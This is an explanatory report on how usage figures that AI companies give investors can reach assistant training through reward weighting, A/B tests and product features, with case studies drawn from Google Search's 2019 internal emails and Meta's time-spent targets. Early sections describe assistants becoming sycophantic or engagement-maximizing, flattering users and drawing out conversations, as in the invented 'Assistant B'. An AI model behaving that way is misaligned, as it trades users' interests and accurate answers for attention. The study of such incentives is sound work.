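# How the usage figures AI companies report to investors affect the behavior of their assistants

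## What usage figures measure and how they can reach a model's training

AI assistants are programs that answer questions, write text and carry out tasks in conversation with a user. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Meta AI are among the best known. They are expensive to build and run. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash during 2026, according to *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026). Companies that need this much capital have to persuade investors that people want the product. They often do this by publishing usage figures, which measure how many people use the assistant, how often they return and how long they stay. A usage figure is an investor-facing metric when a company gives it to current or potential investors, whether in a prospectus, an earnings report, a funding pitch or a public announcement.

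Usage figures describe engagement, meaning how often, how long and how actively people use a product, regardless of what they gain from it. Usefulness is how well the assistant gets users what they came for and how much time and effort that takes, as users judge it later or as a test of outcomes shows. Engagement and usefulness often rise together, since people tend to stop using a tool that doesn't help them. But an assistant can also hold people's attention by flattering them, drawing out a conversation or prompting them to come back. A company under pressure to show engagement may end up building that kind of assistant, perhaps without anyone there intending it.

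### Active users, sessions and retention

Daily active users (DAU) are the distinct people who use a product at least once in a day. Weekly active users (WAU) and monthly active users (MAU) are the same count over a week and a month, respectively. Someone who opens ChatGPT on all seven days of a week adds one to each of the seven daily counts but only one to the weekly count, the same as someone who opens it once that week. WAU therefore measures how many people use a product but gives almost no information about how often they use it.

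Analysts get at frequency by dividing one count by another:

DAU/MAU ratio = average DAU over the month ÷ MAU for that month

The ratio of average daily users to monthly users equals the average number of days each monthly user was active, divided by the number of days in the month. This is because the sum of the daily counts includes each user once for every day of use. Meta reported an average of 2.96 billion daily users of its apps for December 2022 and 3.74 billion monthly users. That gives a ratio of about 79%, or between 24 and 25 days of use in a 31-day month. A person who uses an assistant once a week, for one serious question, would have a ratio of about 14%.

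Two further measures follow people through a visit and over time:

Session length = time at the end of a visit − time at its start (or the number of messages in between)

Retention after time t = users from a starting group who are active at time t ÷ all users in that group

Companies choose how to define both session length and retention. If a user asks for a recipe, cooks for forty minutes and then asks about the sauce, a company that ends a session after thirty minutes of inactivity records two very short visits, while one that waits an hour records a single visit of more than forty minutes. Similarly, "thirty-day retention" can mean the share of people active on exactly the thirtieth day or the share active at any time in the fifth week. The second definition nearly always gives a higher figure because it covers more days.

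The biggest decision is what counts as "active". Suppose 1,000 people open an assistant's app in a week, 700 of them type a question, and another 200 people use the assistant only through a button in another app. The company could accurately report 700, 1,000 or 1,200 weekly users, provided it gave its definition. The definition also determines what can raise the figure. If opening the app is enough, a phone notification that gets people to tap will raise the number of daily active users even when nobody asks the assistant anything.

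Meta's filings show how much estimation a mature user count involves. Its quarterly report to US regulators, *Form 10-Q* (2026), counts people as active if they visited at least one of Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. Many people hold several accounts, so Meta uses machine-learning models to match accounts to individuals from device information, internet addresses and user names, and calibrates the models against surveys. It estimates the margin of error at about 3%. Meta's *Earnings Presentation Q4 2025* reports 3.58 billion daily users, so a 3% error would be roughly 107 million people, more than the largest quarterly increase in the previous two years (80 million). An error that recurs every quarter would mostly cancel out of the trend, so the growth may well be real, but outside readers can't check this.

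### Who chooses and defines the figures

Meta explains its method, but companies that have not yet listed their shares often explain much less. When OpenAI (2026) announced a $122 billion funding round on March 31, 2026, it reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly active users and over 50 million subscribers. It also claimed that ChatGPT had six times the monthly web visits and mobile sessions of the next largest AI app, and that total time spent was four times that of the next largest app and "4x all others combined". OpenAI defined none of these terms. Read literally, both time comparisons can be true only if no third app takes up any time, so "all others" presumably excludes the next largest app. Two months earlier, OpenAI's chief financial officer wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) that daily and weekly users were both at all-time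 highs, but gave neither number. Friar also wrote that as AI systems move "from novelty to habit", usage becomes more persistent, and that this predictability strengthens the platform's economics.

Investors use such figures. When the research firm PitchBook (2026) scored the durability of OpenAI's market position, it cited 905 million weekly users and weighed this against a fall in ChatGPT's share of AI web traffic from 86.7% to 64.5% in twelve months.

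The annual reports that companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, contain financial statements, which follow accounting standards and are examined by an outside auditor. They also contain a narrative, Management's Discussion and Analysis (MD&A), in which managers explain the results. Active-user counts usually appear in or beside that narrative, outside the audited accounts. The SEC's *Commission Guidance on Management’s Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition*, dated January 30, 2020, names "daily/monthly active users/usage" among the metrics it covers. The SEC prescribes no formula for active-user counts, but it expects a company that discloses such a metric to define it, show how it is calculated, explain why it is useful to investors, and state how management uses it. A company that changes its method should consider disclosing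 the change and its effects, if they are material.

Companies can largely choose and define their own usage figures. The SEC notes that subscriber counts and similar operating statistics are not "non-GAAP financial measures", so the stricter rules that require companies to reconcile adjusted profit figures with audited ones do not apply to these statistics. But companies must not mislead, and they must disclose any figure that is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Their top executives must also certify the company's controls over what it discloses.

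The guidance does not address metrics outside MD&A, as the law firm Proskauer pointed out, though the firm advised companies to consider similar explanations in earnings releases and investor presentations. In a letter reproduced on JD Supra, a site that carries law firms' articles, SEC staff noted that a broadcaster cited unique users and subscriber losses on its earnings calls, and asked it to discuss them in MD&A or explain why not. A private company raising money has no MD&A, but the general law against securities fraud still applies to it. OpenAI was in that position in March 2026. It filed confidentially for a stock market listing that June, as Fortune (2026) reported, and has since postponed the listing to 2027. Its rival Anthropic listed in November 2026, according to *OpenAI Has a New North Star, and It's Not More Users* (Yildirim, 2026).

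According to a footnote in the guidance, investors should be able to see a business "through the eyes of management", so the metrics a company publishes "should not deviate materially from metrics used to manage operations". This is sensible protection for investors, and it means that a published usage figure is, at least in principle, a clue to what managers watch.

### How an assistant learns, and how a company tests it

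A language model first learns to predict what comes next in a vast collection of text. Post-training then shapes how the model answers people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), written after the company withdrew an overly flattering version of ChatGPT, describes post-training as having two parts. Engineers first train the model on ideal responses written by people or by existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to a prompt, a scoring system rates each one, and the training procedure makes higher-rated responses more likely.

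The scores often come from a reward model, a separate model that engineers train to rate answers using examples of better and worse ones. These examples can come from paid reviewers or from user signals, which are user actions that can serve as training data, such as a thumbs-up, a choice between two answers or a further message. Developers usually combine several scores. OpenAI lists scores for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them, and notes that the weight given to each affects how the model behaves.

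Changing how signals are weighted can reverse what the model learns. Suppose a model could give two answers to a question about a business plan. The candid answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for how much users like it, while the encouraging answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If accuracy carries 80% of the weight, the candid answer wins by 0.82 to 0.74. If the two signals count equally, the encouraging answer wins by 0.80 to 0.70, and training will push the model toward it. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. A weighting like this is enough to produce some sycophancy even if nobody has told the model to flatter.

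A company can try a candidate model in an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares what they do. Because assignment is random, a difference between large groups is probably due to the version. OpenAI runs such tests on a small number of users before a release and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and "usage patterns". It did not specify which patterns, but they could include whether users return daily or how much time they spend.

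### From the investor's figure to the assistant's behavior

A usage figure has to pass through four steps before it can change how an assistant behaves:

1. The company shows the figure to investors.
2. Managers tell teams to reach it, which makes it an internal target.
3. A team makes a product or training decision in order to reach the target.
4. The assistant behaves differently as a result.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Investor-facing metrics are public almost by definition. Internal targets become known through court exhibits, leaked memos, former employees and, occasionally, the company itself. The reasons for a training decision are even harder to establish, and showing that behavior changed requires comparing versions of the assistant. When a company promotes its user numbers and has an ingratiating assistant, it is therefore easy to assume, without evidence, that internal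 targets and training decisions link the two.

Even when a public figure matches an internal target, the match doesn't show which led to the other. A company may adopt a target because investors watch it, or publish a figure because managers already use it, as the SEC's footnote encourages. It may also want more users for reasons that have little to do with investors, such as keeping them from switching to a competitor.

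The Information's headline *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Active Users Seven Months After Target* indicates that OpenAI had set a target date for reaching a number it also advertised to investors. In December 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo that near-term revenue now mattered most, ahead of "proxy metrics" such as weekly users. His reason was that a public company would face "increasing scrutiny on our business metrics", as Constantin relayed from Bloomberg, which had seen the memo. Brockman was therefore citing investors' attention as a reason for choosing an internal target. This evidence comes from a press report of an internal document and concerns revenue, so it supports a general link between investors' attention and internal targets but does not show that weekly users ever shaped ChatGPT's training.

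At the third step, a usage figure can enter in three places.

**As a training reward.** Reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer, but daily active users (DAU) is a single count for all users on a given day. Engineers would have to convert it into a score for each answer, for instance by training a reward model to predict whether a user will send another message or return the next day. The next message is easier to use because it arrives within moments and clearly follows one answer, while a return the next day depends on many other things in the user's life. But the next message is ambiguous, because people write again both when an answer interests them and when it is wrong. Of the three routes, this one affects behavior most directly, because training adjusts the model toward answers that score well, over a very large number of examples.

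A company can use daily active users, session length or retention directly when it tests a model for release, because an A/B test compares groups of people. Each test exerts little pressure, since the company is only choosing among existing models, but the choices add up. OpenAI described five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each combining many small adjustments that it had tested separately. If usage decided even some of those choices, the assistant could drift a long way in a direction that nobody had proposed. Tests also favor changes that raise usage quickly, because a two-week trial can detect an immediate increase in visits but not users tiring of the product after three months.

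Usage figures can give a company a reason to add product features. Reminders, notifications and suggested follow-up questions can all raise usage without any change to the underlying model. The difference hardly matters to the user, because an app that sends a message every evening is a more insistent assistant however its model was trained. When OpenAI announced a planned "superapp" that would merge ChatGPT with its coding and browsing tools, it wrote that unifying them would let it turn advances in capability "directly into user adoption and engagement". OpenAI was writing for investors, and its engineers may have had other reasons to merge the tools. Doing so may also save people trouble.

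### Two assistants with the same results

An invented example shows how much usage figures can differ from the help people receive. Each of 1,000 users brings five tasks a week to an assistant. Assistant A solves each task in one two-minute visit, each on a different day. Assistant B solves the same five tasks, but its answers are long and incomplete, so each user needs two extra visits, one on each of the week's two remaining days, and every visit takes eight minutes.

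| In one week | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Visits | 5,000 | 7,000 |
| Session length | 2 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Time per user | 10 minutes | 56 minutes |
| Average DAU | about 714 | 1,000 |
| WAU | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Time per solved task | 2 minutes | 11.2 minutes |

The DAU for A is 1,000 × 5 ÷ 7, since five-sevenths of its users have a task on an average day. If every week looks the same, the DAU/MAU ratio is 71% for A and 100% for B. B is the better business by daily users, DAU/MAU ratio and time spent, while WAU is the same for both. Only the last row shows that B's users spend more than five times as long to get the same result, and a company can calculate that row only if it knows which tasks were solved.

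If the company judged an A/B test between the two by DAU or time spent, it would choose B. Thumbs-up ratings might favor either version, since users who see only one have nothing to compare it with.

Some of B's users would leave. By a rough calculation, B could lose 285 of its 1,000 users and still report a higher DAU than A, or lose 821 and still report more total time. WAU, however, would fall with the first departure, so a company that uses weekly users to guide its decisions has some protection against building B, provided that its users have a good alternative and notice that they need one. A flat monthly subscription also discourages building B, because the extra 46 minutes per user consume computing power and bring in no revenue. With advertising, the extra minutes provide more room for ads.

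Users sometimes want to spend the extra time. A student who spends 56 minutes working through a proof may gain more than one who copies it in ten. The example excludes this possibility by stipulating the results, but real usage data do not rule it out.

### Why measurable goals crowd out the others

Well-meant incentives can lead people to build Assistant B, even though few set out to do so. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom explained how this can happen. In their model, an employee divides limited attention among several tasks, and the employer can reward only what it can measure. Suppose there are two tasks, an hour of work is equally tiring on either, and only one can be measured and earns a bonus. The employee then has every reason to spend all of their hours on the measured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the examples of teachers whose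 pay depends on test scores, who may neglect curiosity and writing, and factory workers on piece rates, who may produce more goods of worse quality.

From this they conclude that the harder it is to measure one part of a job, the weaker the incentives should be on the parts that compete with it, and that in some cases a fixed wage with no bonus is best. They also show that an employer can split the measurable and unmeasurable work between different people, or restrict certain activities outright. A company uses this kind of restriction when it forbids reminders, or when it blocks any model that fails a sycophancy test, however well the model does with users.

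The model is about people and pay, so it fits product teams with usage targets better than it fits a neural network, which has no attention to divide. The conflict between quality and the measured figure is also more direct in the example of the two assistants than in the factory. Quality suffers in the factory because volume takes up the time. An engineer who made Assistant B's answers shorter and more complete would lower the very figures that the team has to raise.

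Goodhart's law describes the problem more generally. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once authorities rely on it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Daily return may be a fair guide to usefulness among assistants that haven't been tuned for it, because people abandon the poor ones. Once companies tune for it, the assistants with the highest daily return will include some that resemble B, and nobody can identify them from the number alone.

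## Google Search in 2019: query counts and a quarterly revenue target

Google Search in 2019 is an unusually well-documented case of executives bringing a financial target to the people who design a product that answers questions. It answered most questions with a list of links, so it was not an AI assistant in the present sense. The US Justice Department and a group of states sued Google for illegally maintaining a monopoly in search, and their lawyers put internal emails into evidence at the trial in autumn 2023. According to these emails, in early 2019 Google's finance and advertising executives wanted the search team to increase searches and daily users because search revenue was falling behind its forecast.

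Users pay nothing to search. Google earns money from the ads it shows with the results, and its search revenue is the product of two quantities:

Search revenue = (number of queries ÷ 1,000) × revenue per thousand queries

A query is a single search, and Google's staff call revenue per thousand queries RPM. The ads team can raise RPM by changing how Google prices or displays ads. The search team produces the unpaid results and has more influence over how often people search. In the email thread *Getting ridiculous* (Gomes, Fox and Thakur, 2019, exhibit UPX2044), Nick Fox, the search team's head of product, compared Google to a factory in which the ads team was responsible for the price of the widgets and the search team for the quantity. Fox understood the ads team to be complaining that the search team did too little about quantity.

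By then the ads team relied heavily on price to increase revenue. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Closing Statement* reproduces a 2018 Google presentation showing that revenue had grown by about 20% a year for several years, as gains in RPM (revenue per thousand queries) made up for a shrinking contribution from query growth. For revenue to grow by 20%, RPM has to rise by 9% if queries grow by 10%, and by 14% if queries grow by only 5%. In an internal document released by the U.S. Department of Justice (2023), a member of Google's ads staff discussed a 20% RPM goal for 2019 and explained why the ads quality team would have to work harder than before to reach it.

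Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported advertising revenue to investors every quarter, along with the percentage changes in paid clicks (clicks on ads) and in cost per click (the average amount an advertiser paid for one). It did not publish the number of queries or the number of people who used Search each day, so investors would notice a shortfall in queries only as weaker revenue or fewer paid clicks. Within Google, increasing queries was a way to raise the revenue that Alphabet reported.

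### Why the search team would not promise a number of daily users

On February 1, 2019, finance staff met the search team's leaders and asked for more daily users on desktop computers, about 2 million in the United States and 1 million in Germany. A follow-up email proposed raising the goals by 3 to 4 million in all. The writer pointed out that this would not change the headline goal of 1.85 billion (apparently daily users worldwide) but would make the search team's goals match the assumptions behind the sales staff's quotas. The writer also worried about how it would look if search aimed for less than the revenue plan required.

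The increase was only about 0.2% of the headline goal, and Shashi Thakur, a vice president of engineering, objected to its precision. Thakur told the finance staff that there was "no knob to tune" to produce a given number of daily users. The ads team could adjust a model and predict the effect on RPM, but whether someone searches on a given day depends mostly on whether they have something to look up. Thakur called daily active users a "tracking metric". The search team worked on improvements that tended to go along with more daily users and then watched the count. Adding a few million to the goal would not change what an engineer did.

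Fox was less sure. The ads team met its targets through a long series of small changes, and he wondered whether the same method could increase the number of daily users. He expected it to bring in few new people. He thought it would more likely get existing users to search more, or to search on more days of the month, which would raise the DAU/MAU ratio.

Ben Gomes, the head of search, called such tweaks "engagement hacking". As a mild example, he said that an ads team in charge of the results page would have people working on the fonts of the tabs. He said such work had not appealed to him in the past but might be useful. He had been more worried about other methods. Three months earlier, forwarding an email about a *Wired* article, Gomes (2018) told Fox and Thakur that growth was the right aim but had to benefit users first, and he gave "excessive notifications" as an example of what could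 damage Google in the long term.

### Good search can lower the number of queries

To make his main argument, which was about queries, Thakur asked his colleagues to imagine search as a shopping mall. Each store is a "user journey", meaning a task such as choosing a camera or planning a trip. Each product the shopper examines is a query, and each purchase is a click on an ad. The search team wanted people to come back often and find reasons to visit different stores. It also wanted each store visit to be efficient, with shoppers finding the right product without examining twenty others. Efficient visits mean fewer queries per task and perhaps fewer ad clicks.

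The argument is easier to follow if the number of queries is split into three factors:

Queries per day = daily users × journeys per daily user × queries per journey

Suppose 100 people use a search engine each day, each with three tasks, and each task takes four queries, for a total of 1,200 queries. If better results cut the average task to three queries, the total falls by 25% to 900, even though users complete the same tasks in less time. If people then come to trust the search engine and each bring it a fourth task, the total returns to 1,200. Thakur expected this kind of recovery, but only "in the long term", and the ads team had a revenue target to meet that quarter.

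He concluded from this that the team could not "finely optimize" for daily users without hacking engagement, and could not do so for queries without abandoning its work on efficient journeys. The conflict over queries is the more serious problem, because a query target gives a team a reason to leave a search engine worse than it could be. With a target for daily users, a team might simply miss it because it has too little control over the number.

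Thakur wanted to use journeys per daily user instead. In the example, this figure stays at three when the results improve and rises to four when people bring more tasks. He told his colleagues that the metric was new and still in development. It can rise even when the search engine loses users, if the people who leave bring only one task a day. It also counts a journey that ends in failure the same as one that ends with an answer, unless Google can tell them apart.

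### A 2% goal and the fear of a leak

On February 4 Google was about to publish its company goals, called OKRs (objectives and key results), to its staff. One goal was to increase commercial queries, roughly searches by people who may want to buy something, by 2% in 2019. Thakur asked how the search team could commit to this when helping users find what they need more efficiently might reduce queries in the short term. He proposed promising compound growth by 2021, which would leave time for any losses to reverse.

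That evening Thakur reported that a colleague, Ellen West, had solved the problem. West was afraid of "leaks that create investor expectation" and had asked for the query growth numbers to be taken off the list. The revised list, which had no growth figure, committed Google to improving search for people with commercial intent, launching specialized results in several subject areas and increasing the diversity of user journeys.

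Concern about investors therefore changed what Google wrote down, but the search team kept the aim. Thakur wrote the next morning that the team would still want an internal goal that included query growth, and that the full statement should remain the goal agreed with the ads team. A year later, the SEC advised companies that their published metrics should not differ much from the ones they use to run the business. Someone at Google had kept an operating metric off even the staff-wide list in case investors began to expect it, so anyone trying to infer the company's internal targets from its public figures would have missed this one.

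The executives also disagreed about which changes to count. Fox suggested crediting the team for changes that raised commercial queries, such as a prompt to resume an earlier shopping task, and leaving out changes that lowered them by making journeys more efficient. Thakur replied that both kinds of change affected the same product and the same user. Fox's method would have stopped penalizing engineers for efficiency, but it would have rewarded them only for raising queries, so they would still have had a reason to shift their time toward that work, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. Thakur also doubted the 1% and 2% figures, since nobody had worked out which projects would add up to them.

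### The code yellow

On February 5 Jerry Dischler, a vice president in charge of ads, and his colleague Shiv Venkataraman declared a "code yellow" for search revenue. This is Google's term for a problem that needs urgent attention, and OpenAI has since declared a "code orange" and a "code red" of its own. The announcement, exhibit UPX2043, survives in Fisher and Dischler's *CONFIDENTIAL* (2019) because Darin Fisher of the Chrome browser team forwarded it to Gomes. Dischler and Venkataraman warned that Google was likely to end the quarter significantly behind. They gave three causes:

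- Query growth was well below forecast, especially on desktop computers, and Chrome might be contributing.
- The ads team was slightly later than the year before in launching changes that would raise revenue.
- Some advertisers and sectors were spending less than expected.

The emergency would end once revenue had met its forecast for at least a week and the ads team was on track with its revenue launches. Neither condition concerned the quality of search results. However, Dischler and Venkataraman asked search and Chrome only for one person from the two teams to lead an urgent analysis of the shortfall in queries. Fisher guessed that Microsoft's Edge browser and new Windows 10 computers were a large part of the cause. If so, queries were falling short because people had moved to another browser, and changes to the results page would have done little to bring them back.

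Gomes thought it was fine for his team to investigate lost queries but not to help with lost revenue. Early the next morning, he wrote that Search was "getting too close to the money" and that he was concerned that growth was all anyone was thinking about. When a government lawyer read him these words in 2023, he attributed them to frustration over one particular goal. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023), he testified that the ads team also wanted to keep users for the long run and that the two teams' incentives did not differ, but he agreed that more queries meant more revenue for Google.

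The code yellow lasted seven weeks. Engineers from search and Chrome were moved to investigate why queries had slowed, according to *Google's 2019 'Code Yellow' blurred line between search, ads*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Star. Revenue recovered before they had found the cause. Prabhakar Raghavan, then the head of ads, told Gomes in March that "heroic RPM engineering" had rescued the quarter but that queries were still weak. Without "drastic steps on the query side", he wrote, Google would badly miss its plan for the year.

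### Gomes's case against the query metric

Gomes made his fullest argument against counting queries in a draft reply to Raghavan. The draft, an email of March 23, 2019 to Fox and Thakur, is PSX00204 in the U.S. Department of Justice's list of trial exhibits, *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. Google LLC* (2023). Gomes testified that he did not believe he had ever sent the reply.

In the draft, Gomes pointed out that Google could easily produce more queries if it was willing to harm users. It could turn off spelling correction, so that people who mistyped a word had to search again. It could also turn off ranking improvements, or cover the page with "refinements", which are suggested ways of narrowing a search. Zitron's *The Man Who Killed Google Search*, a highly critical account from 2024, quotes another passage in which Gomes said he was "deeply deeply uncomfortable" with engagement hacking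 and argued that the best answer to weak query numbers was an experience that made people want to come back.

Gomes told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that Google would never have taken such steps and that he had written the draft in annoyance. But he also wrote in the draft that queries would have a "subtly bad effect as a launch metric", a figure that teams check before releasing a change, even if everyone agreed not to do the bad things. He did not explain how in the passages read out in court, but the metric probably affects close decisions. If two versions of a page look equally good, a team with a query target will choose the one that produces slightly more queries. If an improvement saves users a search, its engineers will have to explain why the number of queries fell. Such choices add up over hundreds of releases, as they can when a company picks models by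 A/B test.

The draft also contains a complaint that most of the search team's new staff had gone to growth projects, leaving too few people for research. In court, Gomes called this an overstatement. He said many of his engineers were working on ideas that might never succeed, and that meeting more of people's needs would increase usage anyway.

He and Raghavan eventually settled on a different metric, "semantic user needs". Google groups similar queries from one visit and counts the group once. Someone who searches for "costume", then "Halloween costume", and leaves has made two queries but expressed one need. A later search for a restaurant in Washington would count as a second need. Gomes said the count should rise when people use Google for a wider variety of tasks, even if they make fewer queries. It measures usefulness better than raw queries do because rephrasing a question doesn't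 raise the count. But it is still based on queries, so someone who gives up after one search may add as much to it as someone who finds the answer.

A figure from the same hearing suggests the change cost Google less than the ads team might have feared. The government's lawyer asked whether 78% of Google's revenue came from needs that took only one or two queries. Gomes didn't know, and the court admitted an internal presentation on the subject. If the figure is right, shortening longer searches would put only the other 22% of revenue at risk.

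By late April, the company goal also reflected the search team's objections. Google's *2019 Commercial OKR* (2019), a slide presentation, set a target of increasing commercial visits instead of commercial queries. The slides include warnings that it was easy to raise queries in the short term in ways that hurt users, and that revenue might grow more slowly than visits. One of the principles was "Revenue is a motivator, not a decider". The presentation also proposed drawing people back through new "entry points", so a team could still raise the new figure with prompts. It called for search and ads to work together on new features from the start, to bring in advertising revenue sooner.

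### The Chrome change and the street's expectations

A week later Dischler asked colleagues to consider making a product worse to meet a quarterly forecast. About seven months earlier, Chrome had released changes to its address bar, which people can also use to search. All the teams involved, including ads, had approved them. The changes reduced searches, as Google had expected. The reason isn't in the emails, but it was probably that people could go straight to a site they already knew.

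The debate is in exhibit UPX0522. Anil Sabharwal, who ran Chrome, had been willing to undo the changes at a meeting on April 29. The next day he asked to hold off. Everyone agreed that undoing them would be worse for users, he wrote, and some people in an experiment that removed them had reported the removal online as a bug. The experiment had increased queries, by a percentage that the public copy of the email blacks out. His team had found other ways to get queries back:

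| Change in Chrome | Status in the emails |
|---|---|
| "Entity suggest", which appears to suggest people, places and other named things | Approved, with release planned for May 1 |
| "Tail suggest", which completes queries that nobody has typed before | Approved, with release planned for May 1 |
| More search suggestions in the address bar, placed nearer the top | Experiments to start at once |
| A further address-bar feature to raise queries | Planned within weeks |
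| Suggestions of locations | Planned for June |

Sabharwal presented these as good for users as well as for query volume. That is plausible for the two approved features, since completing a query saves typing. It is more doubtful for moving search suggestions toward the top of the address bar, because they may push down the website the person wanted. Fox agreed that users were better off with the changes, but he did not think they mattered much to the experience of Chrome as a whole, and he considered the lost revenue large. His main worry about undoing them was that it would demoralize the Chrome team.

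On May 1 Sabharwal proposed releasing the first two features and deciding on the rollback after Google's developer conference, partly to avoid bad press. Two days later Dischler (2019), in *Important SQV Update*, asked whether they should reconsider the rollback sooner. If Google missed its plan, he wrote, the sales staff would miss their quota for the second quarter in a row and "we miss the street's expectations again". This was not what Ruth Porat, Alphabet's chief financial officer, had signaled to investors. Dischler expected the share price to fall again if that happened, and thought this would hurt morale. He asked for more queries from Chrome as soon as possible, through a rollback or "very scrappy tactical tweaks" such as changing the spacing on the new-tab page to make the search box more prominent.

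Dischler explicitly linked investors to the product. He also wrote that he did not want to poison any team's culture, and that he had not pushed harder for a rollback because he did not want people to think its purpose was to raise the ads team's revenue. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he agreed at the trial that he had been trying to "get creative" to meet the quarterly revenue target. The thread shows that Chrome's managers chose and scheduled other features partly for their effect on queries. It ends with his question unanswered, so it does not show whether Google ever undid the Chrome changes.

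Dischler also wrote that the search team was working with his team to speed up a new mobile layout, due by the end of May, that would be "very revenue positive". Zitron points out that Google redesigned its mobile results that month, replacing the green label on ads with a small black one and making ads look more like ordinary results. The timing fits, so this may be the layout Dischler meant, but he did not describe it.

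### Google's reply

Google denies that any of this affected its unpaid (organic) results. During the trial, spokesperson Peter Schottenfels told Bloomberg that neither Google's ads systems nor the ads shown for a query affect those results. After Zitron's article appeared, Google repeated the point about its ads systems to Search Engine Roundtable (2024), a site that covers the search industry. Google cited Dischler's testimony that the organic team operates independently and takes no data from the ads team for its rankings.

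Zitron had suggested that a large update to search rankings in March 2019 reversed earlier protections against spam in order to raise queries. He said this was a guess based on the timing and on reports that previously demoted sites had gained traffic. Google called it baseless speculation and said it had designed the update to improve quality. None of the emails connects the update to the code yellow, so they aren't evidence for his guess. He also presents Raghavan replacing Gomes as head of search in 2020 as a victory for the ads side, but the emails don't include Google's reasons for the change.

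Zitron's *In Response To Google* is stronger on another point, its objection that a statement about ads systems does not address pressure from ads executives. Advertising may have no effect on Google's ranking software even while ads executives ask the people responsible for search and Chrome for more queries. The changes they discussed in response were mostly to suggestions, the address bar and page layout. These all affect how often people search and what they click, and Google could change them without altering the order of its organic results.

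## Facebook and Instagram: time spent as a goal and as evidence in court

Facebook put its usage figures at the center of its reports to investors, whereas Alphabet did not publish the number of searches on Google. For the first quarter of 2016, Facebook reported 1.09 billion daily active users. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, added that people spent an average of more than 50 minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram and Messenger. The company, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, reported daily users every quarter until it replaced them with "daily active people", a count across all its apps. The reports did not regularly include time spent, which executives mentioned when they chose to.

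Meta also set internal targets for time spent, and much of the evidence for this came out in three court cases in 2026. Zuckerberg accepts that Facebook once had such targets but says it dropped them around 2017. Lawyers for the people and states suing Meta used later documents to dispute that the company had dropped them.

### Time goals in 2015 and 2016

In a 2015 email that jurors in Los Angeles later saw, Zuckerberg listed a 12% increase in time spent as one of the goals for 2016. How much pressure this put on the product depends on whether the goal was for the total time of all users or the time per person. Facebook could have reached a goal for total time without anyone staying longer, because its daily users grew by about 18% during 2016, from 1.04 billion to 1.23 billion. A goal for time per person would have required someone who spent 50 minutes a day to stay another six minutes.

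A 2016 email about Instagram gave the overall company goal as "teen time spent", according to The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’*, an account of the states' trial against Meta in Oakland. The article takes its title from an internal study of long-term retention among children aged roughly 10 to 12, although Instagram's rules bar children under 13. A lawyer for California told the court that Meta had found it better for people to start using the app younger.

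Lee (2026), in *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’*, reported that Zuckerberg conceded having set goals for employees to increase the time teenagers spent, while the company was trying to expand its revenue and number of users. He did so in a deposition recorded in 2025, which jurors in New Mexico watched the following March. Zuckerberg called time spent "one of the major engagement goals" and said that the company had focused on other metrics from some point in 2017. The target is better documented than those at most companies because the chief executive admitted to it under oath.

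The target is harder to connect to particular features. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) describes a diagram from a May 2020 Instagram presentation, with arrows leading from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions" to "Less Time Spent". Staff evidently understood that notifications increased the time people spent. But according to Zuckerberg, time had stopped being a team goal about three years earlier, and the diagram does not show why Instagram sent the notifications it did. Witnesses also described a 2018 internal report that classed autoplay, endless scrolling and low-value notifications as "addictive-like".

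### The news feed change of January 2018

On January 11, 2018, Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's news feed would show more posts from friends and family and fewer from businesses and media outlets. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall, but he also expected the remaining time to be more valuable. Facebook's shares fell by about 4.5% the next day.

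Three weeks later, Facebook reported its results for the last quarter of 2017. Zuckerberg told investors that Facebook had begun to show fewer viral videos during that quarter and that its changes had together reduced time spent by roughly 50 million hours a day, or about 5%. That is a little more than two minutes for each of its 1.4 billion daily users. These changes came before the January announcement, so the figure does not measure the announcement's effect. Facebook also reported that its daily users in the United States and Canada had fallen for the first time, from 185 million to 184 million. Its shares dropped in after-hours trading, recovered the same evening and closed about 3% higher the next day.

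Advertising prices probably explain much of the investors' calm. Facebook's average price per ad had risen by 43% in a year, while the number of ads it showed had grown by only 4%, and revenue was up 47%. Because most of the growth came from higher prices, revenue could keep growing even if Facebook showed slightly fewer ads. The episode is evidence that a company can lower a usage figure on purpose and tell investors so. It is weaker evidence of what Facebook would have done in a quarter when revenue was behind forecast, as Google's was a year later.

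Facebook also had a commercial reason to want less passive viewing. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (2021), Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of the Wall Street Journal drew on internal documents copied by Frances Haugen, a former employee. They reported that people had been commenting and posting less during 2017, and that staff feared users would eventually leave Facebook. People can spend several minutes watching a viral video without posting anything their friends could reply to. Showing fewer of these videos reduced the time people spent on Facebook but might keep more of them as users in the long run.

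### What the new score rewarded

To carry out the change, Facebook adopted a measure called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, which gave points for what people did with a post. Hagey and Horwitz reported these weights:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on how the two people were connected, for instance as friends or strangers. The feed's software predicted how likely a post was to produce each kind of interaction and moved posts with high expected scores toward the top.

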